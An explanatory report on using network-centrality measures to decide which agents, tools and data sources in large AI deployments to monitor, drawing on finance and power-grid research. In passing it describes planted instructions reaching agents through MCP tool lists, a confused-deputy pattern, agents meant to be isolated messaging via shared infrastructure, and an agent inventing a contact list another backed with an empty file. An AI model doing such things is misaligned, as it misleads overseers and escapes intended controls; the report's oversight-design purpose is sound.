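# Ranking the agents, tools and data sources in large AI deployments for oversight

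## Why oversight has to be rationed, and where the ranking methods come from

Large AI deployments consist of many separate programs, known as agents, which call software tools, read shared data sources and pass results to one another. The people who run such a deployment have a limited number of reviewers, monitors and audits, so they must decide which parts to watch closely and which to leave to routine checks. One way to decide is to rank the parts by a score that estimates how much damage would follow if a part failed or someone tampered with it, and to watch the highest-scoring parts most closely. Most of the candidate scores come from network science, the study of how things connect and spread, and from bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis.

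The Singapore bank DBS illustrates the size of the problem. A chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents there assembles the credit memos that support loans to large companies, according to Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*. The agents gather annual reports, news, internal notes and competitor analysis into a draft, which a relationship manager questions before anyone approves a loan. Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, said that failures get harder to trace as an agent takes on more tasks in sequence. For argument's sake, he put the pace of progress in what agents can do at "5x" and in governing them at "1x". The Business Times reported that DBS staff had also built 10,000 personal agents within a few months of the bank offering the option in late 2025.

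At Uber, the obstacle to full oversight is the volume of work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Uber staff told an industry conference the company had more than 1,500 agents active each month, more than 60,000 agent runs a week and more than 10,000 internal services. At five minutes per run, reading them all would take a person 5,000 hours a week, the full-time work of about 125 people.

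Both companies supplied their own figures, and Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, warns that most published results are self-reported. The two companies may also be unusual. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Customer-facing systems typically passed a query from a routing agent to a specialist, often with only one agent active at a time. But the same firms had plenty of agents, which could interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. So in many organisations the connections that matter probably run through tools and data, and a ranking of agents alone would miss them.

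### Agents, tools, data sources and the protocol that joins them

Reid and colleagues define an agent as a large language model inside software that loops through planning a step, acting and observing the result. Unlike a fixed sequence of prompts, this loop lets the agent change course in response to what it finds. A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as one that sends an email or edits a file. A data source is anything the agent reads from, such as a customer database, a folder of contracts or a news feed. "Component" covers agents, tools and data sources, as well as shared services such as the language model or the company that hosts it.

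Many deployments connect agents to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The company has since given it to a fund under the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. A program that offers tools or data over MCP is a server. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, set out what happens when an agent uses one:

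1. The application that runs the agent asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry has a name and a specification of the inputs the tool accepts, and usually a description in ordinary language.
2. The application puts this list in front of the language model.
3. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs for it.
4. The application calls the tool, and the result goes back to the model, which reasons or acts on it.

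Text from outside therefore reaches the model twice, first in the list of tools and again in the result. Through the list, whoever controls a server can influence an agent before it calls any tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification tells implementers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It adds that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so each team has to do so. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that use MCP and reports that developers have no conventions to follow for human oversight.

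Tang and colleagues found 124,267 distinct server projects across 17 online marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tools from their source code. *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) assembled a separate dataset with 78,302 candidate server projects. These counts cover what people have published and reveal little about what any one company runs. Tang and colleagues' data are still relevant to ranking because they show how often tools have substitutes. When the tools were grouped by what they do, 98.5% had at least one alternative; 18 tools could send an email through Gmail, for example. Yet nearly a quarter of the 58,915 capabilities in the classification had only one tool. If one of the Gmail tools breaks, an agent can in principle switch to another, but if a tool with no substitute fails, every task that needs it stops.

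### What oversight consists of, and why it runs short

Oversight here means keeping agents' activity visible to the people responsible for it, in a form they can understand and act on. Its forms require very different amounts of resources. Logging records what each component received and produced, and a team can usually log everything. Automated checks run on the logs or on live traffic; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tracking each agent's error rate, unusual volumes of messages between agents, and the share of tasks that end up needing a human. In human review, a person checks an output before it takes effect. In an audit, someone examines finished work; Reid and colleagues propose sampling completed tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and where they could have stepped in. Limits on permissions cap what a component can do whether or not anyone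 is watching.

Human review is the first resource to run out. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than their overseers can keep up. Reviewers keep approving requests, but they come to trust automated outputs too much, and the repeated requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. The problem is hard to see from outside because approvals still arrive on time. The report's remedies include a maximum load per reviewer, which a team can check by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the limit, the team has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or hire more reviewers. *The CASE Framework* (2026), which draws on agent platforms running in large enterprises, describes a similar limit. Once operators had automated the release of new agents, they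 could grow only as fast as they could build oversight.

Reid and colleagues also recommend triage by risk, with automated policy handling low-risk, reversible actions and people reviewing irreversible, novel or high-impact ones. This is sensible, but it sorts actions by how risky they look when they are taken. An agent that summarises a company's accounts does nothing irreversible, but if thirty other agents then work from the summary, an error in it may matter more than a dubious email that a reviewer would certainly have stopped. To recognise this, the team needs to know which agents rely on which outputs, and the same report advises building a graph of how information flows between agents.

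### Nodes, arrows, paths and hubs

A dependency map is a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines. Each node represents a component. The lines are arrows because influence has a direction, and an arrow from X to Y means that X's output becomes part of Y's input. A path follows the arrows from one component to another, and a component's reach is everything that paths from it lead to. A hub is a component with far more connections than most others.

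A hypothetical lending system has six components. A database of company accounts feeds a reading agent, which sends extracts to three specialist agents that look at cash flow, the industry and legal disputes. All three send their findings to a writing agent, which drafts the memo.

The reading agent has four connections, the most in the system, and is the nearest thing to a hub. The writing agent has three connections but no outgoing arrows, so its mistakes go no further on this map, though they may still do great harm because a lender acts on the memo. The database has only one connection, the fewest, but its reach is the whole system. Even with six components, then, counting connections and measuring reach lead to quite different choices about what to watch. Neither method shows how far a fault would actually travel. The reading agent might reject a corrupted set of accounts, or the error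 might pass unnoticed through all four agents after it.

A centrality is any number computed solely from a component's position in the dependency map. Dozens exist, and they disagree for the same reason the two counts do here.

### Two traditions, and a cousin in open-source software

Network scientists developed these numbers to find who is central in a group and who would spread a disease or a rumour furthest. *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's then executive director for financial stability, summarises several of their findings for non-specialists. Haldane explains that many real networks, including the internet, have a few nodes with a great many links, called hubs, and a large number with very few. Such networks withstand random failures well, because these mostly hit nodes with few links, but they are vulnerable to an attack on a hub.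 A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence of safety, since the hubs may not have come under stress yet. A few well-placed links can also connect distant parts of a network, so that a local problem becomes a global one.

Haldane applied these ideas to finance. He compared the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which infected about 8,000 people, killed fewer than 1,000 and cost up to $100 billion. Using data on 18 countries, he argued that between 1985 and 2005 world finance became a dense network with a few hubs. He wanted regulators to map the network, "vaccinate" the institutions most likely to spread trouble, and restructure the network to make collapse less likely.

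According to the speech, markets believed Lehman was a party to around $5 trillion of credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default, but the net payouts came to about $5 billion. The larger damage came from fear, as banks hoarded cash and stopped lending to one another. A perfect map of Lehman's swaps would have shown whom it owed but missed most of what happened. Network methods have the same limitation when applied to AI agents, because harm may not spread through the connections that were mapped.

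Regulators went on to rank banks, but never by network position alone. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, named its first group of global systemically important banks in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The latest list has 29 banks, which must hold extra capital and are scored on interconnectedness, size, substitutability, complexity and cross-border business, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

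Policymakers also disagreed about what to do with hubs. A paper from Brookings (2016) suggests "firebreaks", such as targeted insurance for critical nodes, or forcing the largest to shrink or split. In 2009, however, G20 leaders had deliberately created hubs by requiring standard derivatives to pass through central clearing, according to Nautilus. The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because a hub concentrates danger but also gives the overseer a single point of oversight. Uber deliberately created such a hub with its gateway between its agents and its internal services.

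Software engineers know a related problem from open-source packages, the freely shared code that other programs build on. *AI Supply Chains* (Cen, 2025), a talk on dependencies between AI companies, illustrates it with a well-known cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on one small project that "some random person in Nebraska" has thanklessly maintained since 2003. Like the database in the lending example, the project gets little attention, but everything built on it would fail if it did. Cen's team is drawing a graph of who depends on whom in the AI industry and has found that confidentiality clauses hide many of the links.

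### The question, and what would count as a yes

Evidence can show whether, in a real deployment of AI agents, these measures give the highest scores to the components whose failure or manipulation would spread furthest.

A ranking has to predict measured damage, not just look plausible, and it has to do so better than a rule that needs no graph. The obvious rule is to watch the coordinator, the agent that hands out work to the others. Companies already use other rules that are easy to apply and don't depend on a component's position in a graph. Uber puts tool servers from outside suppliers through much stricter scrutiny than its own. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that Amazon scans agent configurations for a dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

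Suppose a team can closely watch only 8 of a system's 80 components. In a test copy of the system, the team breaks each component in turn and records the damage. If the eight components with the highest scores account for 60% of the total damage, and the eight selected by a simple rule account for 58%, the difference does little to justify the work of mapping the system. The comparison must also include deployments where the score and the rule disagree. When one coordinator communicates with every other agent, almost any centrality measure will rank the coordinator first, so a correct ranking there is no evidence that the measure adds anything.

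## Deciding which kind of failure the ranking is for

Before a team can test a ranking by breaking components, it has to decide how to break them. In the lending system above, the team could switch off the agent that looks at legal disputes. The memo would then arrive with a gap, or not at all, and somebody would probably notice. Or the team could make the same agent falsely report that the borrower faces no lawsuits, and the memo would arrive on time and look complete. No ranking is right for every failure, because every centrality measure depends on an assumption about how things travel through a network.

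### What travels, and by which route

Borgatti's *Centrality and network flow* (2005) classifies flows by the route they take and how they spread. The strictest route is a shortest path. An ordinary path may be longer but never visits a node twice, a trail may revisit nodes but never reuses a link, and a walk has no restrictions. Flows spread by transfer, serial replication or broadcast. In a transfer, the sender no longer has the item after passing it on, as with a parcel. In serial replication, the sender keeps a copy and passes the item to one neighbour at a time, as with gossip. In a broadcast, the item goes to all neighbours at once. Agent deployments contain all three. A support ticket that one agent hands to another is a transfer, a summary that an agent pastes into one message after another replicates serially, and a file in a shared folder is a broadcast to every agent that reads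 the folder.

Betweenness, one of the best-known centrality measures, assumes a particular kind of flow. To score a node, an analyst takes every pair of other nodes, works out what share of the shortest paths between them runs through the node, and adds up the shares. *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data* (Bockholt and Zweig, 2021) explains that this assumes an indivisible item travels to a destination along a single shortest path, and that every pair of nodes exchanges the same amount. A malicious instruction hidden in a shared document meets none of these conditions. Closeness, which scores a node by its average distance from the others, suits broadcasts better, because a broadcast takes every route at once and the first copy to arrive has taken the shortest.

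Borgatti concluded from simulations that standard centrality formulas give the "wrong" answer for flows they were not designed for, and that the most popular formulas do not fit most flows of interest. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* reports his view that analysts should mainly want to know how often traffic passes through a node and how long it takes to get there. Both matter for oversight. For example, a fault that takes a long time to reach a critical component leaves time to catch it.

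Bockholt and Zweig tested how much such a mismatch matters in practice by taking four records of real movement through networks and replacing the assumptions in betweenness and closeness with what had actually happened. One record came from a game in which people click from one Wikipedia article to another in as few steps as they can. The shortest routes from "Train" to "Apple" take three clicks, but all five players who tried it took longer routes through "Food", which is not on any of the shortest ones. Overall, the standard rankings held up fairly well, but some nodes moved a long way, including some near the top. Those errors matter to a team with eight places on its watch list, because it uses only the top of the ranking.

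The test also treated each flow as single items moving from node to node, whereas most faults in agent systems spread as copies of text. Bockholt and Zweig cite a comparison by Ghosh and Lerman of two measures on two datasets where items spread by copying. The measure that assumed copying did better than PageRank, which assumes that items move from node to node without being copied.

### Five failures and the measures that suit them

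In the table below, expected spread is the average number of other components that a fault affects when it starts at a given component. Calculating it requires an adoption probability, the chance that a component that receives a faulty input adopts it and passes it on. The exposure column is an addition to Borgatti's typology, and the last column is inferred from how the measures work, not from tests on agents.

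| Failure | What travels | Does the sender keep it? | Is one exposure enough? | Measures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outage | A stoppage, and sometimes the work that the failed component was doing | The stoppage, yes; the work, no | Yes, unless the receiver has a substitute | Reach along dependencies that have no substitute; a model of load where work moves elsewhere |
| A false claim | A copy of the text | Yes | Often, though the receiver may reject it | Expected spread |
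| A planted instruction | Text that directs whichever agent reads it | Yes | Yes, if the agent obeys | Expected spread from the points where outside text enters, and reach to components with powerful permissions |
| A bad habit that agents copy | A way of working | Yes | Sometimes; agreement among several peers adds pressure | Models of complex contagion, where spread needs reinforcement from several sources |
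| A fault in a shared model | Nothing passes between the agents | Does not apply | Yes; relying on the model is enough | Counts of everything that relies on the model (common exposure) |

The outage is the difficult case because its effects can spread in two ways. Agents that need the missing output stall, then the agents that depend on them stall, and so on. But if there is a substitute, the work moves to it and may overload it.

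A team that worries about several of these failures needs a separate ranking for each. Averaging the rankings would hide a component that is dangerous in only one way, such as a shared model that never sends messages.

Reid and colleagues describe many ways multi-agent systems fail, and most of them fit the table. Their "cascading reliability failure" is an error that the next agent accepts as valid input, which belongs with false claims. They cite Barrak's study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. Reid and colleagues' "confused deputy" resembles a planted instruction. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as authorised. This is why the table includes reach to components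 with powerful permissions.

False consensus, where agents agree on a wrong answer, belongs in two rows because it can arise in two ways. Agents that share a model may make the same mistake independently, or agents may give way to an apparent majority, with each one that does so adding to the pressure on the rest. Both look like a unanimous vote from outside. Scoring the links between agents could help with agents giving way to a majority, but it would miss independent mistakes.

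For outages, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults such as unavailable sub-agents, delayed responses and degraded external services, and measuring whether the system contains or amplifies them. They also point out that sub-agents may keep running with nobody in charge after someone shuts down the supervising agent that launched them, a case that a simple reach calculation would get wrong.

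Two patterns do not fit the table. One is leaks of confidential data. Reid and colleagues say these happened in roughly 40% of cases in tests where agents summarised meetings, even with explicit privacy instructions. Confidential text spreads by copying, like a false claim, but how many components it reaches matters less than whether it reaches anyone who should not see it. A suitable score would count routes to unauthorised recipients.

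The other kind of failure is miscoordination, which accounted for about one in three failures in a study they cite. In their example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on the request without a departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The chatbot's message was accurate but incomplete, so the fault lies in the handoff between the two agents. The map shows that handoff as an arrow, so a ranking of components may miss it.

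### Where trouble starts, what carries it and where to stop it

Even for a single kind of failure, "the most important component" can mean the one where failures start, the one that passes them on, or the one where a check would stop most of them. These are easy to confuse and can be different components.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person contact list. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent lost more than eight hours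 before a person stopped the search.

The problem started with o3 and spread through the shared file system. A ranking by how likely each component is to start a problem would put the file system near the bottom, because it doesn't generate information, but it may have been the best place for a check. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with their creator and the evidence they were based on, which would have distinguished Claude Sonnet's empty file from a real list.

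A map of the lending system shows the same split. The writing agent cannot pass a fault to any other component, but every route to the lender runs through it, so a good check on its output could stop faults from anywhere in the system before they reach the lender. A fault in the database can spread to more components than any other, but a check there catches nothing that goes wrong later.

In *The Key Player Problem*, Borgatti distinguishes finding the nodes whose removal would most disrupt a network from finding the nodes from which something would reach the most others. A health agency does the first when it decides whom to quarantine, and the second when it chooses whom to train so that good habits spread. A node that carries a lot of traffic can be a poor one to remove. In one of his small networks, one node scores highest on every centrality he considers, including betweenness, but removing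 it disconnects none of the others because they have alternative routes. Removing a node with lower betweenness breaks the network into five pieces.

Borgatti then ran both tasks on a network of 63 suspected terrorists, choosing three people each time. His program selected A, B and C to break up the network, and removing them left seven separate pieces. It selected A, C and D to get information to everyone within two steps. The two groups differed by only one person.

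He also shows that the best individuals often don't make the best group. In another example, two nodes each reach five others, more than any other node does, but together they reach no more than either does alone. Pairing one of them with a node that reaches only three covers the whole network. Likewise, a watch list of the eight highest-scoring components may include components that duplicate one another.

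Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, tested the distinction on 51 real networks of between 32 and 9,875 nodes. Several earlier papers had assumed that the best spreaders and the best blockers were the same nodes. Radicchi and Castellano simulated a simple contagion, in which each newly affected node gets one chance to affect each neighbour, with the same probability every time. They proceeded in four steps:

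1. They ranked the nodes as blockers, using two algorithms that look for the smallest set whose removal breaks the network into small pieces.
2. They ranked the nodes as spreaders, using an algorithm that keeps adding whichever node increases the size of the outbreak most.
3. They measured how far the two sets overlapped.
4. They started outbreaks from the blockers, ran each simulation 10,000 times, and compared the results with outbreaks from the best spreaders and from random nodes.

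On average, few of the best blockers were also among the best spreaders. Outbreaks that started from the blockers were often smaller than those that started from the same number of random nodes. Starting from the nodes with the most connections usually produced larger outbreaks than starting from the blockers.

They also varied the probability of infection around the threshold above which outbreaks reach a sizeable part of the network. The best spreaders were much the same at half the threshold as at the threshold itself, but very different at twice the threshold. If agents behave similarly, switching to a model that is more easily influenced by its inputs could change which components are the most dangerous starting points, even if no arrow on the map changes.

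Radicchi and Castellano conclude that attempts to find the best spreaders from the shape of a network alone are "bound to fail". That is probably too strong for this purpose, since counting connections beat the blocking scores and may be a reasonable first guess when nobody has measured adoption. They also started outbreaks from many nodes at once, which they say is a different problem from finding the best single starter, while a fault in an agent deployment will often have one origin. Still, a team has good reason to keep one list of components to audit as sources of trouble and another of components where it will place checks.

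### What happened when engineers added the physics

Power engineers have compared rankings based on a map of the network with a model of what the network carries. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) used 40 areas of the eastern United States grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes, and a standard 300-node test case. They removed nodes at random, or started with those that had the most connections, the highest betweenness, the most power flowing through them or the least power flowing through them.

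They then measured the damage in three ways. Two used only the map: the average distance between nodes, and connectivity loss, which is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation that applied the laws of electricity, disconnected overloaded lines and recalculated the flows until the failures stopped.

The worst attack was different for each measure of damage. Attacks on nodes with high betweenness were worst by distance, attacks on nodes with the most connections were worst by connectivity loss, and attacks on the nodes that carried the most power were worst by blackout size. Removing ten of the nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72%, against 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for ten that carried little power. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 across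 all the simulations and only 0.138 for attacks on high-betweenness nodes. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% led to very large blackouts.

When a node in a power grid fails, electricity redistributes itself across the network and can overload a line far away. In many map-based models, it moves to the nearest neighbour instead. Wang and Rong used a map-based model in a study that attracted government and press attention, and argued that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionate failures. In later simulations by Hines and colleagues, such attacks did the least damage, although the two teams measured load differently.

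The map was still of some use. Hines and colleagues advised defending substations with many connections or high betweenness, along with those that carry the most power. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), a map-based model and a power-flow model agreed on which network layouts were most fragile, but the fragile ones looked much worse in the power-flow model. In *Comparing Different Models for Investigating Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (2017), a model that used only the map failed to reproduce how a blackout unfolded even on a grid with nine nodes.

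The comparison with a power grid fits best when a tool goes down and its work moves to substitutes. If a popular search tool fails and hundreds of agents switch to another, the damage depends on how much spare capacity the other tool has, which the arrows on the map don't show. The comparison doesn't help much in explaining how a false claim spreads, because text doesn't flow according to the laws of electricity.

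In *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph*, Hines, Dobson and Rezaei (2015) mapped which outages tend to trigger others, rather than how the grid is wired. They simulated the loss of every possible pair of lines or transformers in a model of the Polish grid, about 4.2 million pairs, of which 3,170 caused at least one further outage. From the order of the failures they estimated how many further outages each component tended to trigger, and which ones. Most components triggered none, while a few triggered many. The resulting map looked nothing like the wiring, but cascades simulated on it had much the same range of sizes as those in the original simulations. A team that runs AI agents could draw a similar map by breaking components in a test copy of its system and recording what fails next.

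## Building the map of agents, tools and data sources

Before a team can break components and record what fails next, it needs to know what the components are and which of them feed one another. Take a hypothetical insurance company that handles claims with seven components. A web search tool (S) and a policy document store (D) supply information. A research agent (R) uses both to look into each claim, and reports to a coordinator (C). The coordinator passes the claim to an assessor (A), which decides how much to pay, and to a letter writer (L), which tells the customer what the policy covers and what happens next. A payment agent (P) pays whatever the assessor approves. Eight arrows connect them:

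| Arrow | What passes along it |
|---|---|
| S to R | Search results, such as typical repair prices |
| D to R | Policy wording for this type of claim |
| D to A | Limits and exclusions |
| D to L | Standard paragraphs for letters |
| R to C | A summary of the findings |
| C to A | The claim file, with a request to assess it |
| C to L | Instructions for the letter |
| A to P | The approved amount |

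The insurer's engineers could draw this map from memory, but a team with hundreds of components has to build its map from records. Several of the choices it makes in doing so can change the ranking.

### Listing the components

The list should cover every kind of component, including shared services such as the language model. How finely to divide a system into components is less obvious. Suppose D holds policy wording, which the insurer's lawyers edit, and standard paragraphs for letters, which the customer service team edits. If D is a single component, the map shows a route by which a badly written paragraph could mislead the assessor, even though the assessor never reads those paragraphs. Splitting D in two removes the false route. The opposite mistake is to list one tool twice under different names, which makes each entry look less connected than the tool is.

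*Measurement error in network data* lists six kinds of error that a network map can contain, including both of these mistakes. The other four are missing nodes, missing links, nodes that do not exist and links that do not exist. The study simulated all six in an online social network and a network of academic citations. Most of the errors tended to distort scores more where a few nodes had far more links than the rest and where a node's neighbours were often linked to each other. Many agent deployments probably have this structure, because agents cluster around a coordinator or a shared store.

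A workable rule is to split a component if its parts have different editors, readers or permissions, and otherwise keep it whole. Repeated runs of the same agent then count as one component, so Uber would list its 1,500 or so agents rather than their 60,000 weekly runs.

### Drawing the arrows

Arrows point in the direction that outputs travel. Software logs usually record which component called which, and calls often go in the opposite direction to outputs. For example, the research agent (R) calls the search tool (S), but the results travel from the tool to the agent, so the arrow runs from S to R.

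The agent's query also enters the tool, but the team can leave out the arrow from R to S if the tool keeps nothing from the query, because the query can then affect only R, through the results R gets back. If the tool stored past queries and used them to answer other agents, the map would need that arrow. The same applies to any tool or store that an agent can change. When an agent writes to a database, the map needs an arrow from the agent to the database and one from the database to each component that reads it.

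Next, the team can record how often each arrow is used, for example in what share of claims, to separate the main routes from the occasional ones. The busiest arrows aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since one wrong payment instruction may do more harm than a thousand routine status messages.

Each component has its own permissions, which set what it may read, change, send or spend. P can move money and L can write to customers, so a fault that reaches either one can cause harm outside the system. For D, the most important permission is who can edit it.

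Permissions also reveal possible arrows, meaning connections that haven't been used yet. If the letter writer L has permission to save files in D, its output could reach every agent that reads D, even if the logs contain no record of it doing so. The team can mark these possible arrows separately and rank the components with and without them.

Missing a single arrow of this kind can change the ranking a great deal. The original map has eight arrows, and none of them lead out of L, so L has a reach of zero and sits at the bottom of the list. Suppose L does save a copy of each letter in D, which adds a ninth arrow. A mistake in a letter can then get from D to the research agent and the assessor, and from them to the coordinator and the payment agent. L's reach rises to five components, the same as D's.

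The outside evaluator METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through shared infrastructure. So any store that several agents can write to belongs on the map, even if nobody intended it to carry messages.

### Unrolling repeated rounds

Agents often revise one another's work, which creates loops in the map. A plain map doesn't record the order of events, so it can show routes that no fault could take. For example, if the assessor reports its decision back to the coordinator, the map gains an arrow from A to C, and with it a route from A through C to L. But if the coordinator always orders the letter before it hears from the assessor, the decision can't affect that letter.

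To put the order back, the team can "unroll" the map over time:

1. Divide the work into rounds that are short enough for any reply to fall in a later round than the message it answers.
2. Draw a copy of each component for each round, so that the coordinator becomes C1 in the first round, C2 in the second, and so on.
3. Draw each arrow from the sender's copy in the round when it sent something to the receiver's copy in the round when it read it. The insurer gets arrows from C1 to A1, from C1 to L1 and from A1 to C2.
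4. Join a component's copies to each other if it carries anything over from one round to the next. The document store does, so D1 leads to D2. An agent that starts every round with an empty memory does not.

On the unrolled map, the assessor's decision can affect a letter only if the coordinator orders another letter in the second round. The map has no loops, because no route leads back to an earlier round. If L saves its letters in D, a letter can affect later claims but not the claim it was about, unless someone reopens that claim. Unrolling makes the map larger, with 70 nodes for seven components over ten rounds, so it may be best to unroll only the parts of a system that contain loops.

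### What each kind of record shows

A team can find components and arrows in four kinds of record:

| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Which tools and data sources an application can connect to | Whether the application uses them; connections set up elsewhere in the code; most messages between agents |
| Run-time traces | What each component received and sent, in what order and how often | Routes that nothing took during the recording period; channels that nobody set up to record |
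| Permission records | What each component may read, change or send | Whether it ever does so; sometimes, which agent made a request |
| Public registries | Which tools exist and how their publishers describe them | What a particular organisation runs; differences between a live server and its listing |

Run-time traces are the best starting point for a team mapping its own system, because they show which routes were actually used. The other records help fill in routes that are rare or new. For example, agents may switch to a backup search tool only when the main one fails. A month of traces might not include the backup, but the agents would depend on it during an outage.

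Researchers outside a company seldom see its traces, so they have to build the map from public files. MCP-Eco is the most complete public attempt to build such a map for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Tounoussi and colleagues searched public code and found 16,165 projects that appeared to use MCP servers. They checked twelve standard locations for configuration files in each project and found 9,200 declarations, each naming a server the project was set up to use. They then compared the declarations with their list of 78,302 candidate servers, using package names, web addresses and server names. They matched 5,975 declarations to a server and, after removing duplicates, had 5,138 pairs of a project and a server.

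That leaves 3,225 declarations, or 35%, with no known server. The identified pairs average fewer than one for every three projects. Some of the gap probably comes from projects that make their connections in code rather than in one of the twelve places. Tounoussi and colleagues also warn that one of their matching rules can pick the wrong server, and they have not yet measured how often the matches are correct.

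Even a correct match is not evidence of use, because the declarations measure "configured linkage, not runtime use", according to the dataset's description. A developer may have added a server to a file, tried it once and forgotten about it. The pairs also do not record which agent inside a project uses the server, or which agents pass work to one another. MCP-Eco can therefore help show which public servers many projects share, but it cannot be used to rank the components inside a single deployment.

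Earlier surveys recorded even less about connections. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), Guo, Hao and colleagues spent 14 days collecting 17,630 listings from six online marketplaces. Fewer than half were valid; the rest included placeholders, copies and abandoned projects. They analysed 8,060 servers and 341 clients, the programs that connect to servers. Only 6.9% of the projects appeared in four or more marketplaces. The survey listed the clients but not the projects that used them, so it produced many nodes but no arrows between servers and their users.

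Public listings also go out of date quickly. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, combined eleven sources to find MCP servers on the open internet and concluded that no single source was adequate. Of 464 servers confirmed in one round of measurement in July 2026, 41.6% had disappeared about three days later. Developers often put these public servers on shared cloud platforms, so a company's internal servers probably last longer. Padilla adds that a live server can differ from its listing because of its version, its operator's settings or software wrapped around it.

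Permission records have a different weakness, which is that they may omit agents that have access. An MCP server usually holds the passwords or keys for whatever lies behind it, so a database that receives a request from the server cannot identify the agent that made it, and often the server cannot either. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,137 MCP servers in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* and found that 46.4% either did not check authorisation or reused an earlier approval without checking who was calling. If the insurer made payments through such a server, its records might list only P as having access to the money, when any agent that could contact the server might have it. The map should then have a possible arrow from each of those agents to the payment server. To find out which of them use it, the team would have to record the caller's identity before the request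 reaches the server.

### How missing arrows distort a ranking

No team will find every arrow on the map, so it helps to know how far to trust a ranking when some are missing. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) tested how accurate centrality scores remained after links or nodes were added or deleted at random in random networks of various sizes and densities. Accuracy fell smoothly as errors increased, and the pattern was very similar across the measures compared. Scores stayed most accurate in dense networks for every kind of error except missing links, which reduced accuracy less in sparse networks.

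This is fairly reassuring, but real networks are not random, and neither are the gaps in them. *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data* (Shvydun, 2025) tested 16 measures on 113 existing networks. For each network and type of change, Shvydun made 1,000 altered copies with 1% to 30% of the links added or removed, then compared the rankings. In some tests, the added links were more likely to join nodes that already had many connections, or nodes that were close together.

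The measures differed more when links were missing. Counting connections was the most robust. Even with 30% of links removed, its average rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.78, meaning at least about 89% of node pairs stayed in the same order. Most versions of betweenness did worst, because removing one link can reroute many shortest paths. PageRank was among the more stable measures.

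The top of the ranking, which decides the watch list, can change even when the overall order mostly holds. One measure, k-shell, scores a node by how deep it lies in the densely connected core of a network. When Shvydun removed links, the overall k-shell order held up fairly well, but the top group often changed. Counting connections and PageRank did better. When Shvydun added links, the overlap between the old and new top fives averaged more than 0.82 for both measures, on a scale where 1 means no change. That is roughly the average if the top five stayed the same half the time and had one wrong member the other half.

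Errors in link strength mattered much less. When Shvydun changed the strengths by up to 30%, the average rank correlation stayed at 0.89 or higher, although only five networks had the data for this test. A team with limited time should probably look for missing links before measuring exactly how much traffic the known ones carry.

These figures may not transfer well to agent systems. None of the networks had directed connections, most had fewer than 100 nodes, and 44% of them recorded which film characters appeared in scenes together. Stability can also be misleading. Finding the missing arrow from L to D raises the letter writer's number of connections only from two to three, so the count looks stable even though that arrow gives L access to most of the system.

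Shvydun altered only links, but a team can also overlook whole components. *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017) cites earlier work in which rankings became less reliable when the missing nodes were more central. In its own simulations, which removed nodes that tended to belong to the same closely connected group, rankings were generally more reliable than when the same number of nodes were removed at random, although betweenness became less reliable in networks with a few large hubs. Leaving out one department's agents may therefore distort a ranking less than leaving out a single data store that every department uses.

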